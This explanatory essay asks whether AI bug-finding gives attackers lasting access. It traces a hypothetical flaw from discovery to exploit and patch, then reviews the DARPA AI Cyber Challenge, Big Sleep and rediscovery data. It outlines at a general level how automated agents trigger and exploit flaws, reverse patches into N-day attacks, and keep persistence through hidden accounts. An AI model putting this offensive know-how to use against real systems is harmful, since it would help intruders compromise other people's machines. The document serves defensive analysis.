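# Does AI bug-finding give attackers lasting access, or do the flaws get patched away?

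## Vulnerabilities, exploits and access: what could last

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as reading another person's files or taking over the computer the program runs on. Attackers use these flaws to break into computers, and software makers fix the flaws, usually after someone reports them. Finding serious flaws used to require skilled people, who were scarce. AI systems now find them in large numbers, for both attackers and defenders.

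How much AI bug-finding helps an attacker depends on how long the results last. Some people think the advantage is temporary because defenders will find and repair the same flaws. Others think enough flaws will stay open, or enough intruders will stay inside, for the advantage to continue after the repairs. They disagree partly because "last" can refer to the vulnerability, the exploit or the attacker's access. Following one flaw from start to finish makes these differences easier to see.

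### The life of one flaw

Suppose a company sells a program called Packhorse (a made-up example), which offices use to receive large files from their customers. The code that reads an incoming file's name sets aside a fixed amount of memory for it and copies the name in without checking that it fits. A sender who supplies an overlong name therefore overwrites whatever the program stores next to that memory. This is a memory-safety flaw, which means the program reads or writes memory it should not. Such flaws are common in programs written in C and C++, and newer languages such as Rust largely prevent them.

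Many vulnerabilities have nothing to do with memory. CERT/CC, a centre that has handled reports of flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) as any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a security policy. Design decisions, bad settings and coding mistakes can all create vulnerabilities.

Packhorse is on sale for years before anyone notices the mistake. Then, one March, a criminal group finds it. The flaw is now a potential zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, or has not yet fixed, when someone uses it.

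To get into anyone's computer, the group needs an exploit as well as the flaw. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to get a result the attacker wants. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an assessment of an AI model made by Anthropic, treats finding flaws and building exploits as separate abilities. At first the overlong file name only crashes Packhorse, and the group spends some weeks turning the crash into a way of running its own commands. This work would have been more difficult with hardening, which means measures that make vulnerabilities harder to use without removing them one by one. One such measure is a sandbox, which confines a program so that whoever takes it over can reach little else.

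In April the group uses its exploit against a shipping firm. It then creates an administrator account with an inconspicuous name on one of the firm's servers. This gives the group persistent access, which means it can still control the server after the vulnerability it used to enter has been patched.

In June a security researcher who has never heard of the group finds the same mistake. An independent find by a second party is called a rediscovery, or bug collision. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND study of zero-days, separates three questions about privately held flaws: whether others know of a flaw (its life status), how long it will stay undiscovered and undisclosed (its longevity), and what percentage of such flaws other people find and disclose in a given period (the collision rate).

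The researcher writes to Packhorse's maker and agrees to say nothing in public until a fix is ready. This is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing details. The report includes a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw. The maker verifies the report and ranks it against its programmers' other work. Meanwhile both sides keep the flaw secret, although attackers in this story have already found it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and three foreign partners, warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may discover the flaw on their own.

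By August the maker has a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The patch adds a single check on the length of the name, which takes longer to test than to write. Another company sells a line of office storage boxes that also contain Packhorse's code. Those boxes stay vulnerable until that company builds and ships its own update.

In September the maker releases the patch along with a public advisory, and the flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. This is the usual order, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, notes that a CVE may come out before any patch when the case is urgent or the parties do not cooperate.

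The flaw is now an N-day, a vulnerability that is public and has a fix but is still open on machines where the fix is not installed. Publication raises the risk to those machines until their owners install the fix. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers compare the program before and after the patch, locate what changed, and work backwards to the flaw. People who did not know about the Packhorse flaw in August can now attack anyone who has not updated.

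People use "zero-day" in different ways, so two people can disagree about the same case. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings of "zero-day attack": an attack before the maker knows of the flaw, before a fix exists, or before the public knows of the flaw. The April attack on the shipping firm fits all three. An attack in July, when the maker knew of the flaw but was still working on the patch, would fit only the last two.

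In October investigators find traces of the April break-in, and the flaw becomes a known exploited vulnerability (KEV), meaning there is evidence that it has been used in real attacks. CISA and the security firm VulnCheck each keep a list of KEVs. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the agency requires a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy that users can apply before it lists a flaw. It counts failed attempts as exploitation, but not the publication of a proof of concept.

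The traces also give a time to exploit, which is the time from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. For Packhorse it is about minus five months, because the attack came first. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, instead count from the earliest recorded discovery, report or disclosure. Their method gives roughly minus two months for the same attack if the researcher's find in June is on record. They also caution that a flaw often enters a KEV list well after attackers began using it.

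CERT/CC distinguishes a product from an instance, which is a particular copy running on a particular machine. The maker has fixed the product, but each instance stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch. That delay is the patch gap. *To Patch or Not to Patch (2025)* lists the work involved: learning that the patch exists, scanning for affected machines, deciding which come first, testing, deploying, and verifying that the patch worked. A dental clinic updates Packhorse the same week. A county office wants to test the patch first and puts it off until after tax season. The company that made the storage boxes has closed, so they will never get an update. The shipping firm patches within a day, but the patch doesn't remove the dull-looking administrator account.

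### Three things that may last

The claim that AI bug-finding gives attackers lasting access could be about a single exploit, a continuing supply of exploits, or access already gained. An exploit lasts if it keeps working against machines the attacker wants to enter. A supply lasts if the attacker can produce new exploits as the old ones stop working. Access lasts if the attacker stays inside a system after the original way in has closed.

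A supply of new vulnerabilities, a working exploit and access to a system can each last without the other two. Suppose a group has the Packhorse exploit but can't find other vulnerabilities. It breaks into one of the orphaned storage boxes, whose owner restores the box every night from a clean copy. The group loses access each night and regains it each morning with the same exploit, for years.

A second group is good at finding flaws, but makers patch whatever it uses within a couple of weeks, every target installs the patch at once, and the victims clean their machines thoroughly. However, the group keeps building new exploits. If it builds two a month and each works for half a month, it has, on average, one working exploit at any moment (the rate of production times the average lifetime), even though none lasts long.

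The third group uses the Packhorse exploit once, against the shipping firm, the day before everyone installs the patch. It never finds another flaw, but two years later it still logs in through the account it made.

### The argument that the advantage is temporary

The hopeful case starts from the fact that an attacker can use a flaw for a while, but a defender who finds it can remove it. The computer security writer Bruce Schneier writes in his essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (CSO, 2026) that a defender who patches a flaw can "deny it to attackers forever".

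In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin describes the attacker's arsenal as the flaws the attacker has found minus those the defender has also found. When searching is slow and expensive, each side examines only a small part of the world's software, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. Their finds seldom overlap, so the attacker keeps nearly all of the flaws it has found. Cheap AI search could make the sampling dense, with defenders covering most of the code. In the limit, defenders would find every flaw the attacker finds, leaving the attacker with no zero-days.

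Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Others find the same flaw.
2. The maker fixes it.
3. Users install the fix.
4. The supply of new flaws shrinks.
5. Access ends when the flaw does.

For the opening premise to hold, "others" must include somebody who will tell the maker. If a rival gang rediscovers the Packhorse flaw and keeps quiet, the number of attackers goes up and the flaw isn't repaired. The maker may also learn of the flaw without any rediscovery, when a victim catches an attack and works out how the intruder got in. Using an exploit widely therefore makes it more likely that the maker will learn of the flaw and repair it.

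An exploit keeps working on a machine until someone else finds the flaw and tells the maker, the maker ships a fix, and the machine's owner installs it. The exploit's remaining life is the sum of these three waits, so shortening one does little good if another is very long, and the exploit lasts indefinitely if any step never happens. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study of firms with early access to an AI bug-finding model, Mosk (2026) notes that a maker's fix does not show whether or when users installed it.

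None of this stops an attacker who always has another exploit. The argument holds against that attacker only if the supply of flaws shrinks, and fixing flaws quickly is not enough to shrink it, because programmers keep writing new code with new mistakes. Chauvin expects software makers to run AI searches before release, so that fewer flaws ship. Xiao and colleagues would reduce the supply directly, through memory-safe languages and hardening that disables whole classes of exploit at once.

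People most easily take for granted the premise that patching a flaw ends the access attackers gained through it. This is true of some intrusions. An attacker whose code is only in a running program's memory loses it when the machine restarts and has to exploit the flaw again. If the patch has been installed by then, the attacker can't get back in that way.

### What the opposing argument denies

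Someone who thinks the advantage lasts needs to reject only one of the five premises, but the kind of lasting advantage they can argue for depends on which one they reject.

If no one else finds the same flaw, an exploit for it can last, working everywhere the product runs without any defender knowing to look for it. Schneier's essay predicts that attackers will hunt for what intelligence agencies call "nobody but us" zero-days, and will use some of them slowly and sparingly to avoid notice. Attackers can also search where defenders do not. Chauvin gives the example of fuzzing, an older technique that tests a program with large amounts of automatically generated input. Attackers concentrate on the parts of the program that they know the defenders' fuzzing misses. A group that collects enough such flaws can keep drawing on them until the reserve runs out.

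An exploit can also last if the maker never fixes the flaw, though this applies only to certain products. CERT/CC uses the term "forever day" for a vulnerability that will probably stay unpatched indefinitely. The maker may have declared the product too old to support or, as with the storage boxes, may no longer exist. Such an exploit can keep working even after the flaw is public, because owners can do little besides isolate or retire the machine. The news site CyberScoop describes advanced hacking groups already relying on forgotten firmware (the software built into devices) and routers whose manufacturers went out of business long ago.

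An exploit keeps working against anyone who has not installed the fix. Some owners never will. CERT/CC counts this as another kind of forever day and suspects that it is more common where a failed update could endanger people, as in safety-critical systems. Other owners install fixes, but slowly. Every patch points attackers to a flaw, so an attacker who can turn patches into exploits faster than a county office can install them has a new N-day to use there after each release, without ever discovering a flaw. This supply lasts because defenders keep finding flaws, and the more they find, the more patches the office has to fall behind on. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) makes the general point that finding flaws faster helps only when defenders can turn the finds into repairs.

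If the supply of new flaws does not shrink, attackers will never run out of exploits, even if each exploit is short-lived. This could happen in two ways. Each generation of AI models might find subtler flaws that the previous one missed, which Chauvin considers a reasonable possibility. Or new code might introduce flaws as fast as defenders remove the old ones. Schneier's essay gives some support to this second possibility by describing the software that AI systems were writing in early 2026 as generally full of vulnerabilities.

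If access does not end when the flaw is patched, an attacker needs only one exploit to work once, and the access can last even if the other four premises are all true. Defenders could rediscover every flaw within a month, write a patch within a day and install it overnight, and an intruder who got in during that month could still be there. CISA describes successful exploitation as allowing the attacker to perform further unauthorised actions on the system or network. Those actions can include creating an account, copying passwords or moving to a machine that never had the flaw.

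## What automated systems can now find

Both sides of this argument assume that automated systems can search software for flaws largely on their own. How often an attacker and a defender find the same flaw depends partly on how much code these systems can cover and which flaws they miss.

The best-documented test of this ability is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software, whose source code anyone can read. Seven reached the final in August 2025. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, the systems were fully automated and the rules prohibited human interaction.

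### How one system works

The third-placed system, RoboDuck, uses language models at almost every step. Its maker, the security company Theori (2025), has published a full description of it.

RoboDuck starts by reading the code. A conventional analysis program called Infer reports operations that it can't prove safe, and about 99.9% of its reports are false alarms by RoboDuck's criteria. Language models also read the code, one function at a time or several related files together, and list anything that looks like a mistake. If Packhorse had been in the contest, this stage might have reported that a long file name could overrun its memory, along with thousands of false alarms.

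RoboDuck next filters out most of those reports cheaply. A language model classifies each report as likely or unlikely to be real, and RoboDuck turns the model's confidence into a score between 0 and 1. This costs about a tenth of a cent per report. At most, the top-scoring fifth go to an agent, which is a language model that can use tools and act on the results. The agent browses the source code, checks whether the report is valid and adds detail, at about 50 cents per report. For 10,000 reports, scoring them all would cost $10 and sending the top 2,000 to the agent would cost $1,000, compared with $5,000 for sending the agent every report.

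RoboDuck then tries to make the program fail. Another agent writes a short script that produces an input, such as a file with an overlong name. A small test program, called a harness, passes the input to the part of the program under test. If the program doesn't crash, the agent uses a debugging tool to check how far the input got, changes the script and tries again. Three agents built on different models work on the same flaw at once. When one of them crashes the program, RoboDuck stops the other two.

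While RoboDuck looks for an input that triggers the flaw, its patching agent rewrites the faulty code. Once RoboDuck has a triggering input, it runs it against the patched program. If the program still fails, the patching agent starts again with that input as a test. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes this happening with a flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into phones, browsers and many other products. RoboDuck wrote its first patch before it had a triggering input, and later found that the patch was incomplete by running the input against it.

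The same account describes how RoboDuck handled a real flaw in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. The initial report gave little more than a line number and the words "integer overflow". An agent worked out which harness could reach that line, built an input in the right format and triggered the flaw after 40 minutes and about $4.25 of language-model use. Theori had never hit this flaw with fuzzing, despite many hours on many processor cores. But the $4.25 is the cost of a successful run, and RoboDuck rarely managed to trigger the flaw in several other test runs where it noticed it.

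### Why a crash makes the work easy to automate

Language models are often wrong about code, so a system that accepted every report would be useless. RoboDuck can tolerate many wrong guesses because running the program shows which ones are right. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, calls such a check an oracle. The computer's hardware catches some illegal uses of memory. Sanitizers, extra checks that testers build into a program, catch others before they cause a crash. Neither requires human review, so a system can make thousands of guesses and keep the few that work.

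Patches don't have an equally good check. A system can confirm that the patched program builds, survives the triggering input and passes the project's own tests, but Team Atlanta calls such a patch only "likely correct". A programmer could stop some Java programs from crashing by making them ignore every error, but the mistake would remain.

*SoK*, a 2026 study of the whole competition by Cen Zhang and colleagues (not the repair survey with the same short title), measured how often patches that pass automatic checks are wrong. The researchers gave two patching agents the inputs that triggered the competition's flaws, then had two reviewers read the patches. One agent produced patches that passed every automatic check for 57 flaws, but the reviewers found the patches for 26 of those flaws wrong. For the other agent, the figure was 20 of 53. Some patches put a limit on an endless loop without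 correcting what made it endless. One stopped an image program from crashing but gave the picture the wrong colours at its edges. The language models cost about $340 in total, and the reviewing took two person-weeks.

This difference favours attackers because someone who only wants to find a flaw can stop once the program crashes, while the developer still has to check that the repaired program works correctly.

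Some flaws, called logic bugs, never cause a crash. Suppose Packhorse let a customer open another customer's files by changing a number in a web address. The program would run normally and hand over the files, because nobody had written a check for who owned them. To recognise this flaw, a tester needs to know who is supposed to see which files. Zellic, a security firm, writes that earlier automated systems could handle set patterns such as buffer overflows (the original mistake in Packhorse) but could not identify logic bugs.

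Sanitizers can also detect some flaws that don't involve memory. The competition included programs that could be tricked into opening files outside their own folder or running an outsider's commands. A sanitizer can watch for those because the rule is much the same in every program, but there is no such general rule for who may read an invoice. Endless loops are also difficult, because one frozen program looks much like another. In a Java program for handling PDF files, the finalists' systems had trouble telling several such flaws apart, and the easiest one to trigger kept stopping the program before they could reach others.

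Language models can still find logic bugs, because they can compare what code does with what its names and comments suggest it should do. By spring 2026, the former finalists had told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, that AI had been particularly useful for this kind of flaw. But without an automatic check, someone has to read each report and decide whether it is right, which limits how many are worth producing.

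### The 2025 final

In the final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours and analysed 54 million lines of code. The organisers had planted flaws in real programs, mostly new ones modelled on known flaws so that the language models could not simply recall the answers. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average, down from two hours in the semifinal a year earlier.

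Published success rates for the final differ because DARPA changed its count of the planted flaws. Programme manager Carney gave the total as 70 on the day, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The organisers revised it to 63 after a later review. The numbers of flaws found and patched stayed the same.

| Account | Planted flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carney's slides | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) |
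| DARPA's corrected announcement | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |

The 68% is a share of all 63 vulnerabilities, although the corrected announcement describes it as a share of those "identified". The teams patched about 80% of the 54 they found.

The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six of them in C programs. They wrote patches for 11, all in Java programs. The maintainers of one C project had found and fixed the same flaw as the teams in parallel. Zhang and colleagues, who had the full competition database, give higher totals of 25 real flaws and 12 patched. DARPA published the lower figures while the teams were still reporting flaws to maintainers, which may explain some of the difference.

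The most quoted figure from the final is a cost of $152. DARPA's announcement gives it as the cost per competition task, while Carney's slides give it as the cost per success, which could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report, or a bundle linking these together. Neither is the cost of finding a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether on computing and language models, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count. Even that figure is rough, because several teams often paid to find the same flaw.

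### What decided the ranking

Team Atlanta won with 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the lead to its system continuing to run. The organisers released the final's tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system stopped submitting results after the third, and Theori's after the fourth. Another finalist's system produced more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Team Atlanta's system also came close to a serious failure. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that it would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, and that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in every project's name.

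Accuracy also mattered. Theori lost 16 points in penalties, far more than all but one of the teams near it, and finished less than nine points behind second place. Theori let its system submit patches without a triggering input to test them on. Team Atlanta's system could also do this, but the team chose not to allow it.

The finalists used language models in different ways. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain as the most reliant on AI. AI also wrote about 90% of that team's code. Team 42-b3yond-6ug built its search around fuzzing and used language models mainly to suggest starting inputs. Team Atlanta ran several independent bug-finding systems in parallel so that one could fail without stopping the rest.

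To see what the language models added, Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing on the same planted flaws under good laboratory conditions. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63, including three-quarters of those in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Triggering many of these required an input that met a complicated condition, such as a correctly structured PDF file, which random changes to a file are unlikely to produce. A language model can read the code that checks the file and write one that passes. No team managed to produce inputs that had to survive encryption.

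Fifteen of those 22 flaws were in tasks where the system received a recent code change and had to determine whether the change had introduced a flaw. Much of the systems' best work therefore came when they had a hint about roughly where to look, and a published patch gives attackers a similar hint.

So the final was a weaker test of discovery than the 86% suggests, since a reliable system using ordinary techniques would have placed in the top three. It also tested 2025 models. The teams' later work on software in real use is better evidence in some ways. DARPA set aside up to $1.4 million for the finalists to find and fix flaws in important programs, and paid out $830,000 of it. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A Theori researcher said that AI now does in hours security assessments that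 used to take several people six months, often with better results.

Most of this work depends on having the source code. Medical device manufacturers usually supply their software only as binary code, the form a machine runs, which is harder for language models to analyze. Trail of Bits therefore built a new system to examine it.

### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaws

Since 2024, Google has run a bug-finding agent called Big Sleep, built by its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and its team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero. The agent's first real find was a memory-safety flaw in SQLite. Willison (2024), a software developer summarising Google's post, notes that Big Sleep ran on the Gemini 1.5 Pro model and found the flaw in time for SQLite's developers to fix it before release. The project grew out of the observation that attackers kept using variants of flaws that software makers had already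 patched, and an old flaw gives a language model a specific pattern to look for elsewhere.

Google's researchers tried to find the same SQLite flaw by fuzzing and failed. Even so, Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* quotes their view at the time that a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective.

The next SQLite case is more relevant to whether attackers can keep a flaw to themselves. On 15 July 2025, Google's president of global affairs announced in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found a critical flaw, CVE-2025-6965, that was "known only to threat actors", who were about to use it (Walker, 2025). Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack. SQLite's developers had already released the fix on 28 June.

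Big Sleep found this flaw from clues rather than in a general search. A Google spokesperson told The Record that the company's threat intelligence group had seen signs of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not tell what the flaw was. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news*, adds that a person doing the same job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. The defenders therefore had a starting point that they would have lacked if the attackers had left no traces.

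Google withheld much of the information outsiders would need to judge the case. It declined to tell The Record who the attackers were. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that the company refused to give technical details, leaving it unclear what information Big Sleep had received and how Google knew an attack was coming. By September Google had published a technical report on the flaw, which Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, passed on to a security mailing list. The report describes a mistake in how SQLite stores a number, but that doesn't show how much of SQLite Big Sleep had to search to find it.

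The flaw seems to have persisted after the announcement. Android's June 2026 security bulletin included CVE-2025-48595, which OSV's *ASB-A-430889718* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, places in Android's copy of SQLite. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026) repeats Google's warning that the flaw "may be under limited, targeted exploitation" and notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities the next day.

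Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026) calls this flaw the "identical twin" of the one Big Sleep found. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a more secure version of Android, likewise says SQLite published the fix in July 2025. If they are right, many Android phones went unpatched for most of a year after Google said it had cut the attackers off. The Canadian notice gives no date for the suspected attacks, so they could have happened before SQLite's fix or long after.

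### Bug bounties and general-purpose models

Companies also pay outsiders to report flaws in their websites and products, through schemes called bug bounties. In June 2025 an automated tester made by the company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform that runs many of these schemes. HackerOne ranks researchers by reputation points, which they gain when a company accepts a report and can lose when a report is invalid. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the ranking reflects human checking as well as the tool's own work.

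The ranking shows that XBOW could find many flaws that companies accepted as valid, but not how difficult those flaws were to find. A system that tests many websites for common mistakes can collect more points than a person who spends three months on one very serious flaw. The ranking also doesn't record how many false leads the staff discarded, what the search cost, or how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

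RoboDuck and XBOW's tester are specialised systems built around language models. General-purpose models can now do much of the same work with less supporting software. An early sign of this came from the competition study, in which Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents. One, designed for security work, correctly patched 31 of the 63 planted flaws. The other, Anthropic's ordinary programming assistant Claude Code, patched 33.

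In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding serious flaws that the company said it was too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. OpenAI brought out a similar tool. The announcement alarmed many businesses, but the former DARPA finalists were less surprised. Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now".

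The finalists also argued that their open-source tools were similarly effective and far cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 having Claude search a large code base and get little useful information back. Brunson's firm makes a competing tool, so this isn't a neutral comparison. But if cheap public tools can find most of what a restricted model finds, restricting the model gives defenders less of a head start.

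By autumn 2026, AI's effects were visible in the public record of flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find flaws and which types they find. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports from the same analysis that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on a machine from elsewhere. This is some evidence against the idea that AI systems mostly find trivial mistakes.

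### From a crash to a working exploit

Most of these results are counts of flaws, not exploits. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a system proved it had found a flaw by making the program fail, usually with a crash, and did not have to take control of anything. In DARPA's earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, systems built exploits against one another's software, but on a simplified operating system built for the contest.

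Many crashes are no use to an attacker. When Theori's agents examined SQLite in a practice round, they found lots of ways to crash it that the organisers had not intended. Most didn't matter for security, but at least two did. Even a serious flaw can take weeks to turn into an exploit, as the one in Packhorse did. A count of the flaws an AI system has found therefore overstates how many exploits its user has ready.

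There is no reason to expect this step to stay slow, because a program can also check whether an exploit works by seeing if the attacker's command runs on the test machine. An agent can work towards that result by trial and error, much as RoboDuck works towards a crash. In November 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were already using groups of AI agents in this way.

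An attacker who has a copy of the program can safely use trial and error on it, but a failed attempt on someone else's machine can crash the program and leave evidence of the flaw.

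## Whether others find the same flaw

A zero-day starts to lose its value to an attacker when somebody else finds the same flaw and tells the maker. Before AI search, this usually took years. By 2026, maintainers of well-known open-source programs were receiving several reports of the same flaw within days. But most of those reports concern flaws that common tools can find. There is much less evidence about the harder-to-find flaws that a careful attacker would want to keep.

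### How long flaws used to stay secret

The RAND study is the main evidence on how long privately held zero-days last. Ablon and her colleague Andy Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits from a private research group, which they call BUSBY and treat as a stand-in for a government's hackers. The exploits date from 2002 to 2016 and work against products from 64 makers, most often Microsoft and Linux. The researchers checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public.

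The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. Many were still secret when the study ended, and averaging only those that had become public would have left out the longest-lived. Ablon therefore used Kaplan-Meier analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients still alive at the end of a study. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Nothing in the data reliably predicted which flaws would last, although 207 cases may be too few to reveal a pattern.

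Ablon also estimated how often other people find and publish a flaw that the group already holds. For each year, she calculated the share of the group's flaws that others had published by the end of that year, then removed those flaws before calculating the next year's share. The median share was 5.7% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%.

The 5.7% looks too low for an average life of 6.9 years. At a constant risk, that average would mean losing about 13.5% of the flaws each year. The method probably explains part of the gap. The 5.7% is a median, so a year in which many flaws became public gets no extra weight. Also, if the group acquired a flaw in November, other people had only a few weeks to find it before the count.

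These figures describe one group's collection, and Ablon warns that they apply only to similar collections. They also leave out any flaw that a second group also found and kept secret. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that critics of government secrecy about flaws worry most about this kind of rediscovery. It matters less for how long an exploit lasts, because it doesn't lead to a fix.

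*Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, gives a higher estimate than RAND's. They looked for duplicates in the bug records of four open-source projects and found that 268 of 2,649 flaws (10.1%) had more than one finder. The share ranged from 2.4% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, to 21.9% for Android, with Firefox at 17.1%. Their overall estimate was 10–15%, compared with 1–6% in earlier work.

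The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. RAND followed flaws that a skilled group had kept secret, in a wide range of products, and measured what share became public each year. Herr and colleagues started with flaws already reported in four programs that many people search for flaws, and measured what share had a second finder. A flaw that an outsider has already found and reported is probably easier to find than most. The 10.1% also isn't the yearly rate at which attackers' hidden flaws come to light. A second report usually arrives only while the flaw is still unfixed, so the figure may reflect just a few months of searching.

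In a November 2026 review of AI vulnerability research (another *SoK*, or "systematization of knowledge"), Lbath and colleagues point out that coordinated disclosure was designed on the assumption that rediscovery is rare. That assumption was reasonable at RAND's rediscovery rate of 0.87% per 90 days, the usual length of an embargo.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, said that in 2026 the kernel's private security list was receiving reports of the same bug from two different people every day, "something that never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The list received two or three reports a week around 2024, about ten a week in 2025, and five to ten a day from the start of 2026. Most of the 2026 reports were correct.

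By May the Linux kernel project was getting up to three reports of the same issue within two days, Tarreau wrote in *Documentation* (2026), a discussion of the project's reporting rules. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Clemens Lang said he had seen independent groups find the same flaw during an embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, replied that different groups were reporting the same issue in the few days it took to merge a fix.

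Other projects also receive duplicate reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he writes that curl now receives duplicates so detailed that people could not have written them unaided. In a later guide for people who report flaws, he warns that a project may already have seen the same report seven times. Tarreau, who also maintains the traffic-balancing program HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

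Torvalds saw little point in keeping such flaws secret, writing that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). The kernel's documentation now tells people to treat bugs they find with AI as public and to send them straight to the relevant maintainers.

People find duplicates partly because they use the same tools, as Torvalds complained in a message covered in Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. They also look in the same places. Whenever curl announces a set of fixes, Stenberg writes, many researchers give them to AI models and ask for similar mistakes nearby. Duplicates should therefore be most common near recent patches. An attacker who searches a neglected part of the program, or a product that few people study, faces less competition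 than the kernel's figures suggest.

These accounts describe a large change, but none of the maintainers gives the share of reports that are duplicates. One contributor to the oss-security discussion was sceptical, having sent about a dozen flaws to a major project, none of which was called a duplicate. That is too few to settle the matter, because even if 10% of reports were duplicates, a set of 12 would include none more than a quarter of the time.

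Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found through Project Glasswing. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed it about five months after the project began. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he identifies 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. That is under 1% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, but the 18 come only from entries whose details Anthropic had revealed. If all 18 are among the 202 entries that Anthropic had marked as fixed, they make up about 9% of those. Only two entries were labeled "duplicate".

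The number of such cases will probably grow. Anthropic had by then reported fewer than a tenth of its roughly 26,000 findings, because people have to check each one first. The longer the rest go unreported, the more likely someone else is to find them.

Contestants at Pwn2Own, who can win money for demonstrating new exploits, are more like attackers because they keep their flaws secret until the event. Most teams at the 2026 contest in Berlin used AI agents to prepare their attacks, according to Trend Micro (2026), whose Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) runs it. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that two teams broke into the programming assistant Claude Code, and that the organisers already knew about the flaw in both cases.

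ZDI's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Two Results* (2026) lists another entry that used a flaw that an earlier contestant had also used. Three collisions aren't enough to show how often this happens, but they occurred among people with a strong incentive to find flaws nobody else had found.

Software makers' own tools may now find many of the same flaws that outsiders do. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that the company's AI bug-finding system, tested on five years of confirmed flaws in two Windows components, found 96% of the flaws in one and all of them in the other. Microsoft ran this test itself on old cases, and the models may have encountered descriptions of them in training. A change to Google's bug reward programme also suggests overlap. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), outsiders sent the Chrome team more bug reports by March 2026 than in all of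 2025, and the company then changed the programme to favour reports that add to what its own tools find.

### One flaw and a stock of thirty

A simple hypothetical calculation illustrates how faster rediscovery would affect an attacker's collection of flaws. If each flaw has a constant rate of rediscovery and stays secret for L years on average, the chance that it is still secret after t years is e^(−t/L).

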